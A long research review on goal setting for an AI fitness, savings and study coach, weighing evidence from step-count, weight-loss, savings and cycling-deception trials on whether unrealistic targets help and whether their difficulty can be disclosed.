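People with the fixed goal increased their steps more at first, by 2,630 compared with 2,149 in the adaptive groups, though that difference could be due to chance. Their step counts then fell more than twice as fast. By the end they had lost about three quarters of their initial gain, while the adaptive groups had lost about two fifths.

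Adams and colleagues conclude that adaptive goals outperformed fixed ones. They did by the end of the trial, but average gains over the full 110 days were almost the same, at roughly 1,600 steps a day for the fixed goal and 1,700 for the adaptive ones. If the declines were steady, people with the fixed goal were further above their starting level than people with adaptive goals for about the first six weeks. The case for adaptive goals therefore depends on what happened after the trial. If the declines continued at the same rates, the fixed-goal groups would have returned to their starting level about five weeks after the trial ended.

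The results also depended on rewards. People with the fixed goal and the daily dollar had the largest initial increase, 3,333 steps, while people with the fixed goal and monthly payments had the smallest, 1,928. The two adaptive groups increased by 2,192 and 2,105 steps. The daily reward seems to have mattered more when the goal was hard.

Researchers in both trials told everyone, including people with adaptive goals, that the ultimate target was 10,000 steps on at least five days a week. The trials compared that distant target alone with the same target plus an achievable daily goal, so they don't show that people do better without the distant target.

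Researchers later repeated the four-group design for a year with 512 adults, this time measuring bouts of brisk activity lasting at least three minutes. The odds that a person had any such bout on a given day were 2.34 times as high as before the programme with adaptive goals, and 1.66 times as high with fixed ones. Rewards had the clearest effect on minutes of activity, which rose by 16.5 a day among people rewarded immediately and 9.9 among those rewarded later.

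Poirier, Bennett and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of an Activity Tracker- and Internet-Based Adaptive Walking Program for Adults*, tested Walkadoo, an adaptive programme they had developed, on 265 employees of a health company. After six weeks, its users were 970 steps a day ahead of a control group with no programme. Only 309 of those steps came from an increase among users, and the rest came from a fall in the control group. The trial shows that a package containing adaptive goals can work, but it provides little evidence about the goals themselves, because nobody had a fixed goal and the programme also awarded points and badges.

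### What an optimising coach chose

*Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) provides the fairest comparison of goals. The app it tests is also a simple version of the coach that does whatever maximises steps. Each week, the app fits a model to the user's history, predicts how many steps the user would take with different series of goals, and picks the series with the highest predicted step count.

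Sixty-four university employees used the app for ten weeks. During the first week they all had the same goals, rising from 3,000 steps to 6,000. After that, 34 people received the machine-learned goals and 30 had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps. Everyone got the same morning notification, and the same congratulations if they met their goal by 8 pm. No one was paid for steps.

Both groups walked less in the tenth week than in the first. Daily steps fell by 390 with the machine-learned goals and by 1,350 with the fixed goal. The difference of 960 steps was statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 90 to 1,830. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much people walked before they had goals, so the trial can't show whether either kind of goal increased walking.

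According to the published weekly figures, both groups averaged 7,567 steps a day from week two to week six, but over the last four weeks the group with machine-learned goals was ahead by about 480 steps a day. The gap was widest in the final week, so the headline result looks better than those of the preceding weeks. The timing still fits WalkIT, where the fixed goal also did comparably well for about six weeks, and Chapman and colleagues' two-week experiment, where the hardest goal did best. A developer who tests goals for only two weeks may well choose the unrealistic one because the test ends before its effect fades.

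The optimiser did not set unrealistic goals. Its goals averaged less than 10,000 steps, and users met them on between a third and a half of days. With the fixed goal, success fell from 34% of days in the second week to 19% in the tenth. This is some evidence that software told to maximise steps need not set people up to fail. But the researchers had built into the model the assumption that reaching a goal makes people more likely to reach later ones, which favours goals within reach. An optimiser with a different model, or one that planned only a week ahead, might set different goals.

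### Who chooses the goal

In most of these trials, the researchers or their software set everyone's goal. The ENGAGE trial, described in Physician's Weekly, let some participants choose their own. It studied people who had cardiovascular disease or a raised risk of it. A control group wore activity trackers without goals, while four other groups played a game built around a step goal. These four groups differed in whether participants chose their goal or were assigned one, and in whether it applied immediately or was phased in. People who chose their own goal and started on it immediately gained nearly 1,400 steps a day over the control group. No other version of the game produced a significant gain. According to Penn Medicine's *choosing personal exercise goals then tackling them immediately*, the successful group averaged only three fewer steps a day in the eight weeks after the game ended.

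That result counts against assigning a high target and against the idea that a gradual build-up is always better, but it may not apply to everyone. *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity* (Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch health app that gives its users a default goal of 2,000 steps. The company emailed 3,800 of them to ask whether the goal suited them. Of those who wanted a change, 230 set their own goal and 236 let an algorithm set it. Compared with similar users, those who set their own goal gained about 540 steps a day over four weeks, and those who used the algorithm gained about 620.

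The least active users walked more only if the algorithm set their goal, and the most active only if they set their own, perhaps because the algorithm never set a goal above 8,000 steps. The algorithm set easy goals, just below each user's median daily step count, which users were already reaching on most days. People still walked more, but users chose whether to change their goal, so those who did may already have been ready to walk more. Even the 933 who replied that they were happy with 2,000 steps gained about 250 steps a day.

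Joseph, Pituch and colleagues (2026) say in *Comparing 3 Goal-Setting Techniques to Promote Adherence to National Physical Activity Guidelines* that there is limited evidence on whether some types of goal work better than others. Their trial compares a fixed goal, a self-chosen goal, a goal 20% above the previous week's activity and no goal, which is the comparison a coach would want. It has had 24 participants so far, enough to show that a larger trial is feasible.

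### Unrealistic weight goals

People often come to weight-loss treatment with unrealistic targets of their own. In 1997 Gary Foster and colleagues asked 60 women with obesity what they hoped to weigh after treatment. On average, the women wanted to lose about a third of their body weight and said a loss of 17 kg would disappoint them. After 48 weeks they had lost an average of 16 kg, a very good result, but nearly half had not reached even the weight they had called disappointing.

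Clinicians used to advise patients with ambitious weight-loss goals to aim lower so that they would not get discouraged and give up. In 2013 Krista Casazza, David Allison and colleagues included this advice in a list of myths about obesity in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argued that ambitious goals had no consistent link with dropping out or losing less weight, and that in several studies people with more ambitious goals had lost more.

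The research behind this claim is mostly on people who chose their own goals. In a weight-loss trial of about 1,800 people, reported by Jennifer Linde and colleagues in 2005, women with less realistic goals lost more weight over two years. In 2013 Nefertiti Durant and colleagues, including Allison, pooled the available studies and found no significant relationship between people's goals before treatment and their results. In 2016 Amanda Avery and colleagues analysed about 24,000 members of a British slimming organisation. Members who set targets lost more weight than those who set none, and those with "unrealistic" targets lost the most.

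None of this shows that the goals caused the weight loss. Heavier people tend to set bigger goals and have more weight to lose, and determined people may both aim high and stick to their diets. In a slimming club, a member who is doing well has good reason to set a more demanding target, while one who leaves after a month sets no more targets. These studies are good evidence against the old warning that high hopes usually ruin a diet, but they do little to show that a coach could help someone by proposing a target weight that person can't realistically reach.

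Researchers have rarely tested the effect of weight goals by assigning them at random, and when they have, they have tried to make people's hopes more modest. In a small randomised trial that Gretchen Ames and colleagues published in 2005, one group of women received a treatment designed to lower their expectations. Their expectations became more realistic, but they didn't lose more weight than the other group or keep it off better. Casazza and colleagues took such results as evidence that realism doesn't help. The results also suggest that realism does no great harm, which is encouraging for a coach that prefers to be frank, though a trial this small could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

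### False hope

The psychologists Janet Polivy and Peter Herman think that unrealistic hopes do cause harm that shows up over years of dieting. In papers published in 2000 and 2002, they described a "false-hope syndrome" in which people expect to change more, faster and more easily than they can, and expect the change to transform the rest of their lives. Making the resolution feels good because it brings a sense of control. The first weeks often go well, but then progress stops and people give up. They blame the diet or their own lack of effort rather than the target, so they soon try again with the same hopes.

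If Polivy and Herman are right, a person could lose more weight in one programme because of a high goal and still be worse off after five programmes. Linde and colleagues' two years of data can't rule that out. But Polivy and Herman's account is hard to test because people who diet repeatedly differ from others in many ways, and it is difficult to know how they would have done with lower hopes. The psychologists C. R. Snyder and Kevin Rand replied in 2003 that the case against false hope was weak, and that hopeful people generally cope better with obstacles.

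This account matters for a coach mainly because of what people blame when they fail. People who choose an impossible target weight can at least work out that the target was the problem, but if it came from software that has seen all their data, they have more reason to think that the target was sound and that they were not good enough.

### Harm from missed targets

Walking more is fairly safe for healthy adults. No one reported an adverse event in Adams and colleagues' six-month trial, but it had only 20 participants and excluded people with medical conditions that made exercise risky. Running is riskier. In 2025 Schuster Brandt Frandsen and colleagues published a study of 5,205 runners, who got injured more often after a run that was over 10% longer than their longest in the previous 30 days. If the run was more than twice as long, the injury rate more than doubled. But when Ida Buist and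 colleagues randomly assigned 532 novice runners to a standard eight-week programme or a gentler 13-week one, about a fifth of each group got injured. Sudden long runs may be more dangerous than increasing weekly distance quickly. A runner who is far behind an unrealistic weekly goal on Sunday has a clear reason to attempt such a run.

Dropout is the harm the step trials were best able to detect, and they found little sign of it. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, about half of the participants stopped using the app for at least a week, and the share was almost the same with the fixed goal as with the machine-learned ones. But participants were promised a $50 gift certificate for finishing, an incentive few app users have. The evidence from weight-loss clinics is more worrying. Riccardo Dalle Grave and colleagues followed nearly 1,800 patients at Italian clinics and reported in 2005 that those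 who expected to lose the most in the first year were the most likely to leave treatment. The study measured how much patients expected to lose, but a patient can have a dream weight without expecting to reach it, and perhaps the expectation does the damage. That would be a problem for a coach whose high target works by making people believe they can reach it.

Evidence on shame is mostly indirect. In both of Adams's trials, when participants missed a goal, the software sent a neutral message and the next day's goal, to avoid discouraging them. Chapman and colleagues had participants circle a frowning face on each day they missed their goal, but did not report how participants felt about it. In 2025 Paulina Bondaronek and colleagues at University College London analysed thousands of negative social media posts about popular fitness apps. People wrote of shame at logging unhealthy food, irritation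 at notifications and disappointment at slow progress, and some of them gave up. One user's app calculated that they would have to eat minus 700 calories a day to reach their goal. People post when they are annoyed, so the analysis can't show how common such feelings are.

Food targets carry a further risk, because a person who breaks one may respond by eating more. In a 1975 experiment, Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave some students a milkshake before asking them to taste and rate ice cream. The milkshake led dieters to eat more ice cream, apparently because they had already exceeded the day's limit, while students who weren't watching their weight ate less. A dieter who slightly exceeds an impossible calorie limit may therefore go on to eat much more, whereas a walker who falls 2,200 steps short of 10,000 has still walked 7,800.

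For people prone to eating disorders, pursuing a target can become part of the disorder. Cheri Levinson and colleagues (2017) asked 105 people with eating disorders about the calorie counter MyFitnessPal. About three quarters had used it, and most of them thought it had contributed to their disorder. But Samantha Hahn and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 200 undergraduate women at low risk of an eating disorder to use the app for a month or not, and found no increase in symptoms. Neither study compared high targets with low ones. Zhou and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of an eating disorder from their step trial. An app open to the public would have to screen its users to do the same.

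## Field studies of goals for saving, study and work

Savings apps record every deposit, so researchers can measure progress toward a savings goal more reliably than eating or study time. Gimme5, an Italian app, lets people put small sums, such as €5, into investment funds. In September 2017 it added a goal-setting feature that lets users choose a purpose, an amount and a deadline. Gargano and Rossi (2024), in *Goal Setting and Saving in the FinTech Era*, found that people saved more when they set goals.

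The best evidence comes from 122 randomly assigned testers who got the goal-setting feature 50 days before everyone else. In a 2022 draft, Gargano and Rossi estimate that access to it raised saving by €203 a year per tester, and by €715 for testers who actually set a goal. But the comparison could last only 50 days, so the €715 estimate, about €60 a month, probably reflects early enthusiasm. Users in general saved over €65 extra in the first month after setting a goal, but only about €30 to €35 extra a month after that.

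Users reached 30% of their goals. Among those who reported their income, the median person saved 1% of it without goals, planned to save 4.6% with them and saved 2.4%. People can therefore fall well short of a savings goal and still save more than they did before. The coach's 10,000-step goal is meant to work the same way. However, users chose these goals themselves, rather than being randomly assigned different amounts. People saved more with goals of a year or less, and were most likely to reach small, short-term goals.

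### A goal of $11,000

In *Small Cues Change Savings Choices*, Choi, Haisley and colleagues (2017) varied the numbers. They worked with a large technology company that emailed its employees about their 401(k), an American retirement account that employees pay into from their wages and many employers top up. The researchers added one or two sentences to some of the emails and left the rest of the text unchanged.

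In October 2010, a field study covered 788 employees who were on course to contribute between $3,000 and $6,000 that year. A third got the standard email. Another third got the email with the added words "suppose you set a goal to contribute $7,000 for the year", and the rest got the same addition with $11,000 instead. These employees had contributed roughly $3,800 so far, so they would have had to contribute about $7,200 in the last ten weeks of the year to reach $11,000.

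The $7,000 goal had no detectable effect. The $11,000 goal raised contributions by an average of 1.1% of income until early March, or about $420 in total for someone earning $100,000 a year. The effect peaked at 2.2% of income at the end of December and disappeared by April.

Of the savings studies here, this one comes closest to testing an unrealistic target. Only 5% of the employees who saw the $7,000 goal contributed that much by the end of the year, and $11,000 was much further away. The result is encouraging for a coach that favours distant targets, but employees who saw the $11,000 goal also read that reaching it would earn them $2,500 more from the company, compared with $500 for the lower goal. The researchers didn't record whether anyone adopted either goal.

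Choi and colleagues also tried other numbers. The table compares each with the standard email. The company paid its annual bonus in March, when many employees changed their contributions.

| Number in the email | Employees' expected contributions | Effect on contributions, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Raise contributions by 1% of income | $5,000–$16,499 | Down 0.8% before the bonus and about the same afterwards |
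| Raise them by 3%, 10% or 20% | $6,000–$16,499 | No clear effect before the bonus, then up 1.0% to 1.1% for about six months |
| $7,000 goal | $3,000–$5,999 | No clear effect |
| $11,000 goal | $3,000–$5,999 | Up 1.1% before the bonus, nothing afterwards |
| Plan allows up to 60% of income | Under $2,500 | Up 1.8% before the bonus, no clear effect afterwards |

Suggesting an increase of 20% did no more good than suggesting 3%. Suggestions of 3% or more also made employees up to 8 percentage points less likely to change their contributions at all in the first months, perhaps because people who couldn't afford such an increase lost interest. But employees who read about a 1% increase raised their contributions by less than employees who saw no example. A coach that proposes too little may therefore lead people to do less than they would have with no suggestion, even if it describes the number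 as only an example, as these emails did.

### Savings boxes in Romania

High goals look less promising in *When the message hurts* (Andrieş and Walker, 2022). The researchers gave 503 Romanian farmers a box for saving at home, promised 1% interest after three months and asked whether they wanted to set a savings goal. About 30% did. Eight weeks later, randomly chosen farmers got a text message reminding them to save. For some, the message also said that participants expected to save an average of 900 lei (about $225).

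Among farmers who got no message, those with a goal were 15 percentage points more likely to save than those without a goal. The messages cut the chance of saving by 21 percentage points among farmers with goals, and by 23 percentage points among farmers with above-average goals. Andrieş and Walker suggest that reminders drew attention to goals that people could no longer reach.

This explanation is speculative, and neither message mentioned the farmer's own goal. Also, more than four fifths of the farmers who had goals were above the average as the researchers calculated it, so the "high" group was almost the same as the group with any goal. The study is a warning that reminders can backfire, but it provides little evidence about how ambitious a savings goal should be.

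### What a savings target can cost

As with calorie limits, trying to reach a savings target can leave people worse off than having no target. Suppose a coach proposes saving $1,000 a month to someone who can spare $600. They move $1,000 into savings on payday, then put $400 of groceries on a credit card. If the card charges 24% interest and the savings account pays 4%, the extra $400 in savings costs them $80 a year until they clear the debt. If they overdraw their bank account instead, they may pay fees.

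The savings studies provide little evidence on this risk. Choi and colleagues couldn't see employees' debts or their savings elsewhere. They argue that most employees would gain from contributing more, even if they saved less outside the plan, because the company's contributions were generous. Few users of an AI coach will have such contributions to protect them. Gargano and Rossi surveyed users about saving outside the app and found no sign that it had fallen, but people can save more and borrow more at the same time.

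Savings plans with penalties can harm people more directly. In an experiment in the Philippines that Anett John published in 2020, people chose their own penalty for missing instalments, and more than half of those who took up the plan defaulted. If an AI coach let users stake money on an unrealistic target, they would probably lose the money.

Investment targets also depend on the market. Someone with $20,000 in shares who adds $300 a month loses more than six months of contributions if prices fall by 10%. They may do everything the coach asks and still miss a target balance, or reach it in a good year without saving anything. Gargano and Rossi (2025), in *Set it and Forget it*, found that manual deposits in an investment app responded strongly to recent returns, while automatic deposits did not. People who save less after prices fall get even further behind, and they may then take more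 risk to catch up, as players with stretch goals did in the airline simulation. A target balance can also sound like a promise about returns, which financial regulators often restrict.

### Reminders for volunteers in Rwanda

The largest of these studies is *The Effect of Reminders for Self-Set Goals on Productivity* (Abel, Harigaya and colleagues, 2026). It covered 10,187 farmer promoters in Rwanda, volunteers who train their neighbours in farming methods and help them register for subsidised supplies. In a phone survey before the 2021 planting season, each volunteer named three goals: how many farmers to register, how many training sessions to hold and how many farmers to train. The researchers then randomly chose half of the volunteers to get three text messages, each reminding them of one of their goals.

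Across all volunteers, the reminders raised an index of the three results by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. But the messages went out late, after about half of the volunteers had done most or all of their work. Among volunteers who got the reminders on time, the index rose by 0.08 standard deviations, and each measure rose by between 2% and 4%. Late reminders had no effect. The researchers had not planned to divide the sample this way, and volunteers who worked later in the season may have differed from those who started early.

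In a 2025 draft, Abel and colleagues also divided volunteers into four equal groups by how far each goal exceeded the previous year's result. On-time reminders did not help volunteers who aimed to match or fall below that result. These reminders helped most when the goal was about 30% to 80% higher, adding 6.3 registered farmers (7.6%) and 5 trained farmers (9%). In the top group, where the average goal was more than double the previous result, the reminders had no significant effect on either number.

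Abel and colleagues randomised the reminders but not the goals. Within each group, they could compare reminded and unreminded volunteers who had set similar goals, so any difference should be due to the reminder. But the groups contained different kinds of people. A volunteer who planned to triple last year's result might have been careless with numbers or recovering from a bad year, and either could explain why a reminder didn't help. To check this, the researchers looked at motivational texts that didn't mention goals, and found that these did not improve results among volunteers with moderate goals. So those volunteers don't seem to respond to every encouraging message, though they might still be unusually responsive to reminders of their own goals.

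Volunteers who got no reminder had also set goals, so the result for the top group shows only that a reminder had no noticeable effect. The study can't show whether volunteers in that group would have done more or less with a lower goal.

The coach's goal of 10,000 steps is 67% above the user's current average, within the range where reminders helped most. Abel and colleagues call goals in this range realistic, but they also report that volunteers fell far short of them. The study therefore suggests that people can benefit from goals they miss by a wide margin, though this benefit may disappear if the goals are even higher.

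The study did randomly vary whether interviewers asked volunteers about last year's result before or after asking for a goal. Volunteers who had to recall their result first aimed to register about five (4%) fewer farmers and were 7 percentage points less likely to set a goal in the two middle groups. A coach that shows users their records before asking what they want to achieve might have the same effect. The researchers used this difference to estimate how the size of a goal affects performance, but the estimate was too imprecise to be informative.

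Abel and colleagues found no sign that volunteers who got reminders neglected their demonstration plots or did less work on a tree-planting campaign that had no goals. The main results come from the volunteers' own reports, so some volunteers may have exaggerated to match their goals, but late reminders didn't raise the reported numbers, which makes exaggeration less likely.

### Practice exams and grades

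A student's grade depends on more than effort. *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with almost 4,000 students on the same introductory course at an American university. In 2013–14, the researchers asked randomly chosen students to set goals for their exam scores and overall grade. These students did slightly better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The following year, the researchers asked students to set goals for how many online practice exams they would complete. Those students completed more practice exams and did better in the course.

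Clark and colleagues did not set out to test which kind of goal works better, and they ran the experiments in different years. A clear effect in one and an unclear effect in the other is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. But they suggest three plausible reasons for the difference:

- Grades come weeks later, and people who care mostly about the present may not worry much about a distant disappointment.
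- Students may be wrong about how to get a good grade, so a grade goal can lead them to work on the wrong things.
- Luck affects grades, so students can work hard and still miss their goal, while the number of practice exams is under their control.

Students who set higher grade goals got better results, with a correlation of 0.20, but asking students to set such goals had little effect. A researcher who saw only the correlation might wrongly conclude that ambitious grade goals improve results, and the slimming-club records could mislead in the same way.

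### How a goal can get too much effort

*Motivational Goal Bracketing* (Koch and Nafziger, 2017) models how goals help people who put off hard work. In the model, an effort of *e* brings a benefit of *e* later and a burden of *e*²/2 now. When planning ahead, a person weighs the two equally and wants to make an effort of 1. When the day comes, they multiply the later benefit by β, which is less than 1, and make an effort of only β. Koch and Nafziger cite an estimate of 0.9 for β, which gives an effort of 0.9.

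Missing a goal adds disappointment equal to the shortfall. This disappointment also comes later, so the person multiplies it by β too. Each extra unit of effort below the goal is now worth 2β on the day, and the person will work up to 2β, or 1.8, to reach the goal. A goal of 1 therefore gets them to do exactly what they had planned.

Koch and Nafziger assume that people set goals they will meet, but we can also use their model to see what happens when a coach sets a higher one. With any goal above 1.8, the person makes an effort of 1.8 and falls short, so a coach that cares only about effort loses nothing by making the goal impossible. An impossible goal doubles the user's effort from the 0.9 they would make with no goal, but leaves them much worse off. By the standard of their own plans, the net benefit is 0.5 at an effort of 1, 0.495 at 0.9 and only 0.18 at 1.8, before subtracting any disappointment.

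The result depends on β. For someone who procrastinates badly, with a β below two thirds, an impossible goal is better than no goal because of the extra effort it produces, if we ignore the disappointment. The result also depends on disappointment growing in proportion to the shortfall. If disappointment levels off, as Heath and colleagues' theory of reference points implies, a distant goal will produce less effort.

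Koch and Nafziger also ran an experiment in which students could earn money over five days by counting the zeros in tables of numbers. Students with daily goals aimed for more in total than students with a weekly goal, and did more work. Those who thought in weekly totals put work off until later in the week. However, students with goals did not do significantly more than students without them. When students had to count at least one table a day to get paid, which took less than a minute, so many dropped out that students with daily goals did less work on average. A coach that punishes missed days might lose users in the same way.

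### Ambitious actions and accurate outcomes

A coach can set demanding targets for what the user does and give accurate forecasts of what will result. It might ask a student to complete eight practice exams and say it expects a B. It might ask a saver to transfer $150 every payday while forecasting a balance of about $1,700 by December. Both have something to work towards without having to believe that the result will be better than the coach expects.

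The studies of work and saving broadly fit this approach. Cettolin, Cole and Dalton trained workers at small cassava-processing firms in Ghana to track their daily output, then randomly chose some to set daily production goals. Those workers produced 16% more, though no money depended on whether they met their goals. The $11,000 goal in Choi and colleagues' emails was also a target for an action, since employees choose how much of their pay to contribute but can't control what their investments will be worth.

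Savings apps already offer targets of this kind. *Consumer Savings App Strategies and Savings Outcomes*, by the American consumer finance regulator CFPB, looked at the rules that users of the app Qapital attach to their goals. For 81% of goals, users had a rule that saves money when they spend, such as rounding up each purchase, and for 41% they had one that saves a guaranteed amount, such as a fixed sum every payday. Gargano and Rossi's 2025 experiment found that automatic rules increased average savings without reducing manual deposits. A rule that moves too much money could still cause an overdraft, so the coach would also need to forecast the user's bank balance.

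The coach also has to choose the right task. Practice exams helped because completing them improves exam results, but a student who meets a target for rereading notes might learn very little. With an accurate forecast of the outcome, the coach has a reason to change the task if the student does everything asked and still falls below the forecast.

Targets for actions can also be unrealistic. A coach could ask for forty practice exams from a student who will do twelve, and it would have to decide whether to tell the student that the target is unrealistic. Setting targets for actions helps least when the coach wants more of the action itself, as with steps, because the target and the forecast are then for the same thing.

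## Whether a target still works when its difficulty is disclosed

A user who is told they have a 5% chance of reaching 10,000 steps may still reach 7,800, depending on why the high target worked. If it worked by making the user look for more chances to walk and keep going for longer, the coach can disclose the odds and lose little of the gain. But if it worked only because the user wrongly thought 10,000 was within reach, disclosing the odds corrects that belief, and the user may do no better than with a target of 7,000.

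Disclosure also makes the coach's forecast less certain. Its estimate that a target of 10,000 leads to 7,800 presumably comes from people who saw the target without the odds. Until it has records from people who knew the odds, it can't be sure that "aiming there should get you further" is true for a user who knows them.

### Racing a secretly faster opponent

Sports scientists have studied false beliefs about difficulty by misleading athletes about their opponents. In *Effects of Deception on Exercise Performance* (2012), Stone, Thomas and colleagues asked nine trained cyclists to ride 4,000 metres as fast as they could on a stationary bike. After a practice ride and a baseline ride, each man raced twice against an on-screen cyclist that he believed was a replay of his baseline. The replay was accurate in one race, but in the other the researchers had secretly raised the on-screen cyclist's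 power output by 2%.

| Ride | Average time | Average power | Exertion, on a scale of 6 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (baseline) | 361.6 s | 333 W | 18.2 |
| Against a true replay | 358.9 s | 339 W | 18.9 |
| Against a secretly faster replay | 355.4 s | 347 W | 19.6 |

The deceived riders were 1.7% quicker than at baseline and 1.0% quicker than against the true replay. But the experiment had no race in which the riders knew that their opponent was 2% more powerful, so the extra speed could have come from the harder target rather than the false belief about it. The target was also within reach, since the deceived riders beat the opponent's average of about 340 watts.

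In *Improvements in Cycling Time Trial Performance Are Not Sustained*, Jones, Williams and colleagues (2016) compared cyclists who knew how hard their target was with cyclists who were deceived about it. Seventeen trained cyclists rode 16.1 km against an opponent 2% faster than their own best ride. Nine knew this, and eight believed the opponent was an exact replay of that ride. The informed riders improved by 16 seconds on a time of about 26 and a half minutes, and the deceived riders by 18 seconds, which was not a significant difference. On average, the informed riders finished about 15 seconds behind the opponent and the deceived riders about 13 seconds behind. Both groups therefore missed the target but beat their previous best, as a coach setting an unrealistic goal would hope, and knowing the difficulty seems to have made little difference. But with only eight or nine riders in each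 group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

It is also unclear how much the harder target helped. *Deception has no acute or residual effect on cycling time trial performance* (2016), an earlier experiment by the same team, had some of its 20 cyclists race a true replay and others a secretly faster one. Both groups improved, but those with the faster opponent improved no more than the rest. The deceived riders also felt worse and found the race harder than riding alone, while the others did not. *Increased Fatigue Response to Augmented Deceptive Feedback during Cycling Time Trial* (Ducrocq, Hureau and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that secretly faster opponents left riders more fatigued.

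The newest of these experiments is slightly more favourable to disclosure. In *Performance, cardioventilatory and perceptual responses to perceived opponent ability*, Matta, Edwards and colleagues (2026) had 12 cyclists ride for 20 minutes in several conditions. The cyclists averaged 276 watts alone and 283 against an opponent that matched their solo ride. The researchers then made the opponent 2% more powerful. The cyclists averaged 284 watts when told this, and 280 when told instead that the opponent was another participant who might have taken a performance-enhancing drink.

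Only the disclosed race was significantly better than riding alone. But the disclosed and deceptive races did not differ significantly, and the instructions also differed, since the researchers told riders in the disclosed race that following the opponent closely would improve their performance. Riders produced only about 2 watts more against the disclosed faster opponent than against the evenly matched one, with a confidence interval from −7 to 10. Disclosure did no visible harm here, but the harder target gave hardly any benefit that disclosure could have reduced.

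One experiment does suggest that disclosure makes a target less effective. Taylor and Smith (2017), in *The Influence of Mid-Event Deception on Psychophysiological Status and Pacing*, asked ten triathletes to complete the cycling leg of a simulated triathlon at 5% more power than in their baseline event. In one event, the athletes knew about the increase. In another, a false display made them think they were cycling at their usual power. They finished 109 seconds faster than baseline when they knew and 126 seconds faster when they didn't, but the two results did not differ significantly. The cycling pace was compulsory, however, so most of the gain didn't depend on the athletes' willingness to try. In the run that followed, they chose their own pace, and they beat their baseline by 15 seconds after the deception but not after the honest version. Perhaps athletes run less hard when they know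 they have already worked harder than usual.

### What happens when people learn the truth

Some users of a deceptive coach would eventually discover the deception. In *Using deception to establish a reproducible improvement in 4-km cycling time trial* (2016), 14 cyclists raced a version of themselves that had secretly been made more powerful, and learned the truth a day before racing it again. The ten who improved in the first race kept their gains in the second.

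This result suggests that people don't need the false belief once they have done well. But the ten riders are a selected group, and the truth was good news for them because they learned they had ridden faster than they thought they could, whereas a user who learns that reaching 10,000 steps was always unlikely gets bad news.

Jones and colleagues also told their deceived riders the truth, then had everyone ride alone. Both groups returned to about their baseline times. Jones and colleagues argue that the lasting gains in the other experiment came from having an opponent on the screen. Shei, Adamic and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also called *Improvements in Cycling Time Trial Performance Are Not Sustained*, reply that the opponent's presence can explain only part of the gain. Their riders improved by 2.1%, while those who raced a true replay in Stone and colleagues' experiment improved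 by much less. They add that Jones and colleagues raised the opponent's speed by 2%, which takes roughly 5.8% more power, and that this increase may have been too large for deception to add anything.

If Shei and colleagues are right, even a false belief about a target's difficulty stops helping when the target is too hard. They cite two cycling experiments in which deceptions of 5% did not improve performance. A coach that proposes a 67% increase in steps therefore can't assume that lying about the odds of success would work, though walking more is a very different task from cycling at full effort.

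False confidence can also lead to bad pacing. Stone and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dominic Micklewright's team showed cyclists speeds 5% higher than their real ones. When the cyclists later saw their true speed, they tried to ride as fast as they believed they could, and faded over the last third of the 20 km ride. A new runner who believes a coach's false claim about a race time could make the same mistake.

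### Making people think they are falling short

A user who usually walks 7,800 steps a day sees a shortfall most evenings if the target is 10,000. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, studied what happens when people think they are less active than they are. They gave 162 adults an Apple Watch for five weeks. For the first week it showed no step count. After that, randomly assigned groups saw their true count, or one that was 40% too low or too high. A fourth group saw the true count and watched short videos about how beliefs about exercise can affect health.

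Walking changed little in any group. People with the low count walked about 7,000 steps a day both before and after it appeared. The watch would have shown them only about 4,200, but they did not walk more to make up the apparent shortfall. Compared with people who saw an accurate count, they came to see their activity as less adequate, ate more fatty food and less fruit and vegetables, and reported lower self-esteem and worse mental health. Their average blood pressure rose by 3.6 points relative to the other group's, and their resting heart rate by 3.5 beats a minute. The inflated count had little effect, even on how active people thought they were.

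Zahrt and colleagues call the study exploratory. They measured many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and the blood pressure and heart rate results only just reached significance, so either could be a fluke. The researchers also didn't set anyone a step target, and falling short of a specific number might have motivated people more. Still, the results give some reason to think that disclosure could protect users, because someone who knows that the coach expected 7,800 steps can regard 7,800 as a success.

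People who watched the videos came to see their activity as more adequate, and reported that they could manage everyday tasks more easily than people who saw only the true count. The researchers improved how people felt by openly explaining their aim, but these people didn't walk more either.

### Stating the odds

Few experiments have told people how likely they were to succeed. In 1958 the psychologist John Atkinson told women students that they had a one in twenty, one in three, one in two or three in four chance of winning a cash prize for their work on simple tasks. They did best at middling odds and worse at the extremes. This is discouraging, because the coach would disclose a one in twenty chance. But the students were competing for a prize and had no number to aim for, and aiming for a number is supposed to help a walker even if they fall short of 10,000 steps.

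*The Role of Commitment in the Success of Goal Setting* reports an experiment closer to the coach's case. About half of the participants were told that the experimenter thought their chance of reaching their assigned goal was low, and the rest that it was high. What they were told affected their commitment to the goal. More committed participants spent longer on the task, but commitment was only weakly linked to performance. If the low estimate reduced commitment, as one would expect, it may have hurt performance only a little.

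A coach could instead tell users how others have done, for example that one in twenty people with the same starting point reached 10,000. In *Combined Effects of Normative Information and Task-Difficulty*, Martin and Manning (1995) assigned goals to 209 students, gave them this kind of information, and found that its effect on performance depended on how committed the students were. The same disclosure may therefore discourage some users and not others.

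Calling 10,000 a "stretch goal" would be gentler than giving the odds, but a user might take the label to mean a 40% chance. Some designers openly present a hard target as something for the future. The University of Bath describes a virtual-reality cycling game in which players race several replays of their own past rides and a projection of their future self. Players got fit twice as fast as when they pedalled alone, though this doesn't show how much of the gain came from racing the future self.

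### Does optimism help?

The case for hiding the odds assumes that people do better when they are optimistic. Many people believe this, and Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested it by making some participants more optimistic than others before a task. The optimists persisted for longer, but their results didn't improve by as much as other people predicted. This is only partly reassuring for an honest coach, because optimism might matter more for walking, where persisting means taking more steps, than for a puzzle, where a person can spend extra time and still not find the answer.

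Roger Buehler, Johanna Peetz and Dale Griffin found in 2010 that leading people to predict they would finish a task early made them finish earlier if they could do it in one sitting, but not if it had several stages and left room for interruptions. A three-month walking target leaves plenty of room for interruptions, so an optimistic prediction at the start may have little effect by the end.

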